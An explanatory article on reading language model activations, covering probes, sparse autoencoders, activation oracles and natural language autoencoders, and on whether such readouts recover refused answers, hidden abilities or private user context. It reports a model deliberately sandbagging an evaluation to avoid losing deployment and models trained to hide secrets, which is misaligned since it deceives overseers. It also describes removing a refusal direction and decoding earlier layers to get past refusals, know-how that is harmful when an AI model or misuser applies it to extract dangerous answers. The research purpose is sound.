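# Reading a language model's activations to recover refused answers, hidden capabilities and private context

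## What can a model hold inside that it does not say?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and its developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. To produce text, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which can contain information that never appears in the answer.

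An activation readout is any method that turns a model's activations into something a person can use, such as a label, a score, some words or a full answer. An evaluator can use one to look for an ability that a model does not show on a test. Someone else can use the same method to recover an answer the model declines to give, or text that another user typed.

### From prompt to words

Almost all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) treats as the standard design. A transformer first cuts a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of typically several thousand numbers. The model then passes these lists through its layers, often dozens of them, and each layer adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*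 (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in terms of the running list at each token position, called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token.

Each layer works in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions: at the word "is", it can fetch what the model has computed for "capital" and "France". A small network called an MLP then processes each position separately. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, write the two steps, leaving out some technical detail, as

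$$\hat{r}^{\,l-1} = r^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(r^{\,l-1}), \qquad r^{\,l} = \hat{r}^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{MLP}(\hat{r}^{\,l-1})$$

where $r^l$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $l$. Both steps add to the stream, so what an early layer writes can stay there for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, $L$, the model converts the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

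$$P(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(U^{\top} r^{L})$$

The matrix $U$ gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The model picks a token from this distribution (ideally "Paris"), appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Very little of this calculation appears in the model's output. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 40 layers produces 40,000 activations, and only one of them, the last layer's at the last position, directly sets the next word. The others affect that word only by feeding into this one. The model computes all 40,000 before it writes anything, whether its first word begins an answer or a refusal.

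### Where an observer can look

The output text shows only the tokens the model selected. Token probabilities also show the alternatives, which may include a correct answer that was nearly as likely. Activations show the model's intermediate computation on a particular prompt. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same across prompts. They store facts in a form that is hard to read directly, so the usual way to find a fact is to run the model on a prompt and examine the result. Anyone with the weights can do this for any prompt and can also modify the model.

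How much of a model an observer can inspect depends on their access, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, some activations and limited further training. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and alter all activations and see the gradients, which show how the output would respond to a change inside the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for a party that has a system's logs and instructions but none of the model's internals, and so could not use an activation readout.

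Outside evaluators mostly have black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of third-party evaluations. Within that limit, a developer can still lend them a version of the model without refusal training, or let them see its written reasoning. Their time is often short as well. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and, with suitable hardware, have full white-box access for as long as they like. They can therefore see more of that model than an official evaluator usually sees of a closed one.

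### Refusal, sandbagging and withheld knowledge

Models are trained to decline some requests, which is called refusal. Shrivastava and Holtzman, for example, asked chat models for the average IQ of a country. Models tend to decline such questions, yet they give a number when a specially written prompt gets round their training. The refusal hides the answer the model would give, but that answer may be wrong, and for many of these questions no reliable figure exists.

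A model sandbags when it performs below its true ability on an evaluation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI "scheming", describes a test in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that a score above 50% would stop its deployment. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. A model can also underperform without any such reasoning. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a botched attempt to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it, and developers can deliberately train a model to fail an evaluation.

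Withheld knowledge is information that a model can be shown to have but does not state when asked. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give advice that fits a female user and to deny knowing the user's gender. Another of their models gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word.

These last two are model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to show a behaviour so that they can check a method's results against a known answer. A password-locked model, which performs badly unless a set string is in the prompt, is a model organism for sandbagging. The approach only works if the model has learned its secret. Cywiński and colleagues checked this with tasks that require the secret, and their models did about as well as the original models did with the secret written into the prompt.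 It is less certain that the results carry over to models that hide something without such training. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from models that sandbag without being trained to.

### Four cases that look alike from outside

Suppose someone asks a model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the model replies that it does not know. The answer is Oasis. The question comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, who use it to show how little a wrong answer reveals about its cause. At least four things could have happened:

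- The model never learned the fact. Nothing in its weights connects Oasis with the Boardwalk.
- The model learned the fact but does not retrieve it on this prompt. It might well answer the reverse question, where Oasis played its first gig.
- The model retrieves the fact and suppresses it. "Oasis" comes up in the activations, and later layers steer the output towards a denial or a refusal.
- The model could reach the answer only by further computation, for instance by writing out several steps of reasoning from other things it has learned.

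If the model never learned the fact, a readout has nothing to find. If it returns "Oasis" anyway, the name came from somewhere else, such as the prompt, the reader's own knowledge or a lucky guess. But when a large model fails to state a well-documented fact, never having learned it is now the least likely explanation. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as learned if the model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had learned 95–98% of the facts, but without a chance to reason first they failed to recall 25–33%. Developers are likely to train on Wikipedia, so these figures are weak evidence about obscure or deliberately filtered material.

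A fact that a model fails to retrieve is harder to read from its activations. The fact is in the weights, but activations depend on the prompt and may not contain the fact if the prompt did not bring it up. Often, though, retrieval has partly succeeded. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer. On English questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third where that token had ranked below the top thousand. Part of the gain comes from the hint narrowing the possible answers. But the models also solved most of the corrected questions when they could reason at length, which suggests that they already had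 the facts.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether activations hold more of such knowledge than token probabilities do. For each question they took pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs that a scoring method $S$ puts in the right order:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(\tilde{a})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

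They computed $K$ once with scores from token probabilities and once with scores from a simple classifier trained on activations. Across three open-weight models, the classifier's scores showed 40% more knowledge on average, in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries. This is of limited use for extracting answers, because the classifier reads activations as the model processes the question together with a candidate answer. It can confirm "Oasis" if somebody proposes it, but that is much easier than coming up with the name.

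Readouts are best suited to cases of suppression. Cywiński and colleagues assume that a model must represent a secret internally in order to act on it, so a readout should be able to find it. This is convincing when the model is using the secret, for example when the secret is that the user is a woman and the model tailors its advice to her. It is weaker when the model only declines a question, because a model can recognise a forbidden topic and refuse without working out the answer. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the model's activations contain the answer.

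When an answer needs further computation, the activations contain at most the inputs to that computation. A model asked to multiply two six-digit numbers in one step may represent both numbers well but not represent the product at all. If the readout is itself a capable language model, it could do the multiplication, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the first model had the answer. In practice, this case is hard to distinguish from failed retrieval. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had learned but could not recall directly. From the outside, a model that uses the extra steps to recall a fact looks the same as one that uses them to infer it.

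### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The question goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an AI that plans by predicting what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras, and the prediction model would then contain information that its predicted images don't show. For example, a thief might steal a diamond and hack the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. A "reporter", trained to answer questions from the prediction model's internal state, should say that the diamond is gone. But it could instead learn to say what a person watching the screen would believe, and the two strategies give identical answers on every example that people can label correctly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 proposals for telling the strategies apart, and gives counterexamples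 to each main family of ideas. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. It suggests that further work could explore feedback based on a model's internals. But the reporter in the original problem is already an activation readout, and it can still learn to say what a person watching the screen would believe.

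### Who might read activations

An evaluator wants to know whether a low score or a refusal reflects a missing ability, because developers use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. The evaluator often has the correct answers already and doesn't need to recover them from the model. False alarms do harm, so Taylor and colleagues require a detection method to identify models that are sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and clear those that are not.

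Someone who downloads a model's weights to misuse them wants the answer itself. They have full access and no deadline, but usually no answer key, so they may be unable to tell a correct readout from a plausible but wrong one. Instead of reading activations, they can also retrain the model or prompt it in ways that a hosted service would block.

A company that runs a model for others may want to catch abuse or diagnose faults, and it may also be curious about its customers. A firm that builds its product on another company's model normally sees logs but not activations, while one that hosts an open-weight model on its own machines can record everything. Much of what a company could recover is what the customer typed rather than the model's own knowledge. The model certainly received that input, so there is little doubt that there is something to find.

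## How are activations turned into answers?

An activation is a list of numbers, and nothing in the list shows what they mean. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, each activation has 2,304 numbers. Researchers can turn such a list into something readable in several ways, which the table lists roughly in order of how much they can express.

| Method | What it uses besides activations | Labels and training | Form of the answer |
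|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's output matrix | None | A ranking of single tokens |
| Linear probe | Nothing | Labels and a new fit for every property | A number, or yes or no |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing | No labels, but billions of tokens of training data; someone must name the features afterwards | A short list of active features |
| Patchscopes | A copy of the model to run | None | A few words that continue a prompt |
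| LatentQA | A copy of the model to train | Thousands of written questions and answers | A reply to a question |
| Activation oracle | A copy of the model to train | About a million examples, over half of them without labels | A reply to a question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two copies of the model to train | Text summaries to start with, then none | A description, with no question asked |

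A company that has only a log of activations could fit a probe or a sparse autoencoder to them. The other methods also need some or all of the model's weights.

### The logit lens

A model normally converts its residual stream into token probabilities once, after the last layer. The logit lens runs the same conversion after an earlier layer $l$:

$$P_l = \mathrm{softmax}(U^{\top} r^{l})$$

This usually gives sensible words because every layer adds to the same running list, so the state halfway through tends to have a similar format to the final state.

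Suppose a toy model has only two numbers in its stream, $r = (r_1, r_2)$, and two tokens in its vocabulary. "Paris" gets the score $r_1 + 0.5r_2$ and "London" gets $0.5r_1 + r_2$. If the stream is $(2,1)$ after a middle layer, the scores are 2.5 and 2, which softmax turns into 62% for "Paris" and 38% for "London". If a later layer then adds $(-1,1)$, the stream becomes $(1,2)$, the two scores swap, and the model will most likely write "London". The lens at the middle layer shows that "Paris" was ahead at that point, which can't be seen from the output.

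Researchers usually show the results in a grid of layers and token positions, with the top token in each cell. According to *PatchLens* (2026), early layers often produce shallow or apparently unrelated words, and later layers converge on the final answer. A word that is the top token at layer 10 but not at the last layer could be an answer that the model suppressed, or just as easily a rough first guess that later layers corrected. The model can also rely on information that never appears as a top token.

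Some versions of the lens adjust the activation before converting it. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes a lens in general as a decoder from an intermediate activation to the vocabulary, and in a common form it is

$$P_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U^{\top}(M_l\, r^{l} + b_l)\big)$$

The logit lens is the case where $M_l$ changes nothing and $b_l$ is zero. The tuned lens learns both from data because, according to the *Tuned Lens* documentation, the format of the activations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. It needs no labels, since its training target is the model's own final prediction. This target is a drawback for recovering withheld knowledge. If the training text includes refusals, the lens learns to predict a refusal from the middle layers, when an auditor wants the information that the refusal withholds.

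Both lenses return single tokens, but many names and phrases are several tokens long. To handle these, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses the unmodified model to derive a direction from each of a set of candidate phrases, then ranks the phrases by how well their directions match the activation. The method can only find the right phrase if it is among the candidates.

### Linear probes

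A linear probe measures one property that somebody has chosen in advance. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, a researcher runs the model on $n$ prompts, stacks the activations as the rows of a matrix $A$, and puts the known value for each prompt in a list $y$. Shrivastava and Holtzman then use ridge regression:

$$\hat{w} = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}y$$

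The prediction for a new activation $a$ is $a^{\top}\hat{w}$. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. Suppose each activation is a single number, and two training prompts have activations 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4. Then $A^{\top}A = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $A^{\top}y = 2 + 8 = 10$, so the weight is $10/(5+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$ the weight is 2, and the predictions match both labels exactly. With $\lambda = 5$ the weight is 1, and the predictions are half the labels.

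Giving up a perfect fit to the training data makes sense with real activations. There are only about 200 countries to train on, and an activation has thousands of numbers, each with its own weight in the probe. With more weights than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and most of them would do badly on a country the probe had not seen. Small weights tend to work better on new countries.

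Shrivastava and Holtzman gave their models the words "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, an occupation, a politician or an invented person. This prompt didn't ask for the refused information. They took the activation at the last token and fitted a separate probe at every layer. As labels, they used the numbers the models gave when a different prompt got round the refusal. They chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a probe on each example after fitting it to all the others.

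This dependence on labels is the main limit of the method. A probe for average IQ can't predict crime rates, and Anthropic points out that each new property needs a new probe. To train a probe for a refused question, someone must already have a good number of answers, either from the model or from elsewhere. The probe can then predict the answer for further names. It can't answer a question whose possible answers nobody can list.

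In return, a probe has little capacity to invent answers. Shrivastava and Holtzman wanted to check that the activation already contains the link between names and answers, so they preferred a linear model, which is less likely to learn that link by itself. They add that a simple model could still learn it. A probe also takes very little compute, a few thousand multiplications per token, so an operator could run one on all of a model's traffic.

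### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need anyone to choose a property beforehand. It learns a large dictionary of directions, known as features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$a \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training pushes the sum towards the original activation while keeping few features active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text or a mention of money.

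The dictionary is much longer than the activation. Google's first Gemma Scope collection has dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features for the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma-2-2B activation. Google trained the 16,000-feature version on 4 billion tokens and the largest on 16 billion, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), so most users download an SAE that someone else has trained. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a newer set from Google DeepMind for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, with versions adapted to the chat models. The team also says it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Some tools in the new set read several layers together. These are harder to scale because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, according to the technical paper, *Gemma Scope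 2* (2025).

An SAE outputs a list of feature numbers and strengths. To interpret it, a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate each feature most and name the feature. This labelling happens after training, rather than before it as with a probe. But unlike a probe, an SAE can show an auditor an active feature that they would never have thought to look for.

The two can also be combined. The same 2026 paper on natural gradient flow tests SAEs on 113 classification tasks by picking the one or five most useful features for each task and fitting a small classifier to them. This requires labels again, but a classifier that uses five named features is easier to inspect than one that uses 2,304 unnamed numbers.

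### Patching an activation into another prompt

A language model's later layers turn activations into words, and Patchscopes uses them to read activations without any training. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt and copies the activation at some position and layer. They then run the model on a different prompt, the target prompt, and replace one of its activations with the copy. The model continues the second run with the copied activation in place and generates text. *Patchscopes* (2024) treats the logit lens as a special case in which the copy goes straight to the end of the model.

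In an example from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026), the source prompt is "the World Cup winner Italy", and the question is which currency the country uses. The researcher patches the activations for that phrase into the blank at the end of "The official currency of", and the model writes up to 20 tokens. The readout has worked if the model writes "the euro".

However, copying activations into a second run has worked only in a limited sense. The second run uses all of the model's layers and can supply the fact that Italy uses the euro, so the copied activations only had to convey "Italy".

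Pan and colleagues describe untrained patching as brittle. It often puts a middle-layer activation where a token's embedding (the list of numbers that first represents the token) would normally go, and the early layers have never processed anything like that activation. The result can depend heavily on the wording of the target prompt and the choice of layers.

### LatentQA

Pan and colleagues addressed this problem by training the second model to take in activations and answer plain-language questions about them, a task they call LatentQA. The second model, or decoder, starts as a copy of the target model.

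Training data is hard to find because nobody has a set of activations labelled with their meanings. One dataset addresses this by giving the target model instructions whose effect is known. For example, "Imagine you are a pirate" comes before an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the example dialogues, along with questions and answers about how the assistant would behave, such as that it will speak like a pirate. The decoder receives the target model's activations and learns to give these answers. The dataset has 16,732 items: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about information in the prompt.

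If the decoder always received the activations for the word "pirate", it could succeed by repeating the word. So for part of the training, Pan and colleagues withheld the instruction's activations and gave the decoder only those from the question about the sky. Attention carries traces of the instruction into the question's activations, and the decoder has to learn to detect them.

Pan and colleagues took activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and inserted them at the start of the decoder, so that it had as many layers as possible to process them. On six kinds of factual question like the one about Italy's currency, the trained decoder averaged 70% accuracy. Patchscopes averaged 32% and linear probes 38%, although the probe figures come from the earlier Patchscopes work, so the comparison with probes is rough. The probes did better on one of the six, an athlete's playing position,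 with 76% against 65%.

Model size affects accuracy a good deal. In another test, the target model pretended to be one of 25 scientists and the decoder had to help identify which one. Accuracy was 12% when the target and decoder each had 1 billion parameters, 88% at 3 billion, and 92% at 8 billion.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept this design and broadened the training, so that one model could answer many kinds of question. Their oracles learned from a million examples, about 65 million tokens in all, of three types:

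- 64,000 system-prompt questions from Pan and colleagues' dataset, such as what tone the assistant takes.
- 336,000 yes-or-no classification questions, with 48,000 from each of seven datasets. One dataset has film reviews, and the oracle must say whether the review is positive.
- 600,000 context-prediction examples. The oracle receives one or more activations from a passage and must write out the tokens that came just before or just after.

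Context prediction needs no labels, because any text supplies its own answers. To test whether it helped, Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. The first was trained only on system-prompt and classification questions, while 60% of the second's training data was context prediction. The second did better on most measures, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did better still. But predicting the preceding tokens also trains an oracle to reconstruct text from activations, so it may answer a question by recovering the prompt and answering from it.

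The oracle's own prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and then the question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes this prompt, its residual stream has some value $h$ at each placeholder. After the oracle's second layer, the procedure adds the target model's activation $v$, rescaled to the length of $h$:

$$h' = h + |h|\,\frac{v}{|v|}$$

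If $h = (3,4)$ and $v = (0,2)$, then $h$ has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ and $v$ has length 2. Dividing $v$ by its length gives $(0,1)$, and multiplying by 5 gives $(0,5)$, so $h' = (3,4) + (0,5) = (3,9)$. An activation of $(0,200)$ would give the same result. The oracle receives only an activation's direction, not its size, so it can accept activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in size, without separate tuning. Karvonen and colleagues first tried overwriting $h$, as Pan and colleagues had done, but at this layer the numbers at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to adding.

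Training an oracle takes little compute because it changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model that otherwise stays the same. Switching the adapter off turns the oracle back into the target model, so a single copy in memory can produce the activations and learn to read them. Training took 10 hours for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Gemma-2-9B on one Nvidia H100 chip, and 90 chip-hours for Llama-3.3-70B on the larger H200. Someone with a rented chip could make an oracle for a small open-weight model overnight. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on the original models and used them on fine-tuned versions, including ones trained to keep secrets, so each modified version wouldn't need a new oracle.

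Using an oracle takes more computation than using a probe. The oracle writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole model, so one answer about one activation can take more computation than producing the activation did.

Later work has changed most parts of the recipe. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspected that the LatentQA questions encouraged vague answers because the activations often lacked the information needed to answer them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. On their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, this change alone raised a Qwen3-8B oracle's score from 0.24 to 0.31. Adding text written by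 the target model, a stronger injection and activations from five neighbouring layers raised it to 0.44. They still call the gains in capability marginal and put more weight on the answers being more specific and easier to use.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that receives activations from every layer of the target model, each patched into the corresponding layer of the oracle. Three-eighths of the oracle's training data consists of questions about the user.

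An oracle replies in ordinary text, which, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, doesn't show how certain the oracle is. For yes-or-no questions, comparing the probabilities the oracle gives "Yes" and "No" partly fixes this. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when the researchers ranked the cases by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", a randomly chosen sycophantic case ranked above a randomly chosen honest one 83% of the time, so the probabilities contained information that the written answers left out.

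### Why open questions bring in outside knowledge

A probe's ability to interpret activations comes entirely from its labels. It has no background knowledge of concepts such as countries or IQ scores, and it applies the same weights to every activation. A language model used as a decoder has already been pretrained on a large part of the internet, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to accept activations as input. It can then use what it learned about language in pretraining to interpret questions it wasn't trained on. None of the factual questions in Pan and colleagues' test, about currencies or athletes' positions, appeared in their decoder's training data. They could not use a probe for their persona tests because it would have needed the list of possible personas beforehand.

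The same background knowledge lets an oracle work out answers itself, as it might with the six-digit multiplication. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations contain several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess people's backgrounds might combine these clues and report "Irish" anyway.

Someone trying to profile the user may not care whether the target model or the decoder drew a conclusion, as long as it is right, but this matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know whether the target itself holds a belief or has an ability. Most decoders start as copies of the target, so they know nearly everything it knows. Using a smaller or less knowledgeable decoder would reduce the problem, but the results for Pan and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter decoder suggest that it would also lose much of the benefit.

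### Natural language autoencoders

The question can also bias an oracle's answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can easily produce a plausible "yes". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use a question. It describes an activation in words and checks the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it.

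Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the set-up as three copies of one model. The target model stays frozen and supplies an activation $h$. The verbalizer receives $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and outputs its own estimate of the activation, $AR(z)$. To do this, it keeps just the layers of the model up to the one that $h$ came from, and a final learned step converts its last state into the estimate. Training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

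$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

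Training starts with supervised examples, because without them the verbalizer writes nonsense when it gets an activation in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and wrote short summaries of what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are Claude's guesses about what a model attends to, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

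From then on, training uses no reference descriptions. For the open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. Descriptions that lead to smaller errors get higher rewards, and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that score better than the others for the same activation. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it chooses discrete words, and ordinary training can't trace how a small change in its weights affects the error through those choices. The reconstructor doesn't have this problem, so it is trained at the same time by ordinary regression. By the end of training, FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

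The error term doesn't require $z$ to make sense to a person, so the two models could in theory develop a private code. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a penalty for drifting too far from the writing style of the first stage also helps prevent this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in what the words mean. However, a description can be readable and help the reconstructor while still including false details.

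Natural language autoencoders need the most compute of these methods. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, to raise FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is about six times the chip-hours used to train the oracle for Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, though the oracle was trained on somewhat more powerful chips. Once trained, the verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about that.

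Reusing trained autoencoders and averaging activations both reduce the computation needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for several open models, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that one trained on an original model works on lightly fine-tuned versions with little loss in FVE. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried averaging the activations from stretches of up to 256 tokens and describing the average. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. A secret word that shows up mainly at one token became harder to recover as the stretch got longer. Signs that the model had made something up were present throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the stretch extended past the passage.

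Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer more activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had given it one, from a single layer. For Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing supplied activations from 28 layers, plus a weighted mix of those from earlier positions. They ended with a short round of training in which another language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The new version did better on most of their tests. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, which is a way to avoid false claims without being more informative.

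More training doesn't reliably help either. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, some kept rising, some stayed flat and two fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. One of the two measured how often the descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that the model solved without writing out any steps. The other measured how well the descriptions revealed the period in which a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer drops such details in favour of others that do more to rebuild the activation, even if they are less useful to an auditor.

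## Can a readout recover an answer the model refuses to give?

A readout can recover a refused answer only if the model computed the answer and then suppressed it. Studies of how refusal works inside models make suppression plausible, but most show only what a model could have said and don't establish whether it had computed that answer when it refused.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

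$$r = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate for each layer and token position they examined. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions and called it the refusal direction. Removing it means subtracting from every activation the part that lies along it. For example, if activations had only two numbers and the refusal direction were the first axis, removal would turn $(3,4)$ into $(0,4)$.

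The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction largely stopped these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction otherwise had little effect on performance. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 79.9% to 79.8%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

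This is strong evidence that refusal training does not erase knowledge. The edit removes one direction out of thousands and adds no information, so the ability to write the harmful answers must have survived the training. But a model that no longer refuses computes things it would not have computed otherwise, so the experiment leaves open whether the answer was present in the activations of the original, refusing model.

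Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, removed refusal directions from four newer open models that write out their reasoning before they reply. The models complied with more harmful requests, but the method worked less reliably than on ordinary chat models and noticeably damaged general ability. In some of these models, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused.

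### Decoding from earlier layers

If late layers suppress an answer, bypassing them might reveal it. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, which has 40 layers. The model refused every request in a standard collection, so they had another language model reword the requests to look less suspicious. They set aside 100 of the reworded requests for testing, and Llama responded to 39% of these without any intervention.

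They then took the activation for the first token of the reply from an earlier layer and passed it straight to the end of the model, much as the logit lens does. The model wrote the rest of its reply normally. They repeated this for every second layer and counted a request as answered if any layer after the thirteenth gave a response. The response rate rose to 56% by this measure. They concluded that harmful content is often still present in earlier layers when the final text is safe.

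The results support a weaker conclusion, because the best single layer reached 40%, one percentage point above the ordinary model. The rest of the gain comes from pooling about 13 layers, which gives each request about 13 chances to get a response. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that different layers contain safeguards against different requests. That is possible, but disturbing the first word in any way 13 times might also turn some refusals into answers. Giving the ordinary model 13 varied attempts at each request would help distinguish these explanations.

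The method also changes only the first token, and the opening of a reply strongly influences the rest. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses this effect, supplying the first words of a reply to find out what a heavily refusing model can still do. After the first token is changed, all of Llama's layers help produce the answer, so the answer need not have existed in the early layer. The grading was also lenient, because a reply counted even if it only indicated willingness to answer.

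Refusal wording seems to form in the later layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers. All of the refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At the position where the model wrote "sorry", that word first ranked top at layer 22 or 23 in all 17 cases. However, the model had already written "I'm", so the refusal may have been determined earlier. The result also doesn't show that the earlier layers contained an answer.

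### Probing for refused numbers

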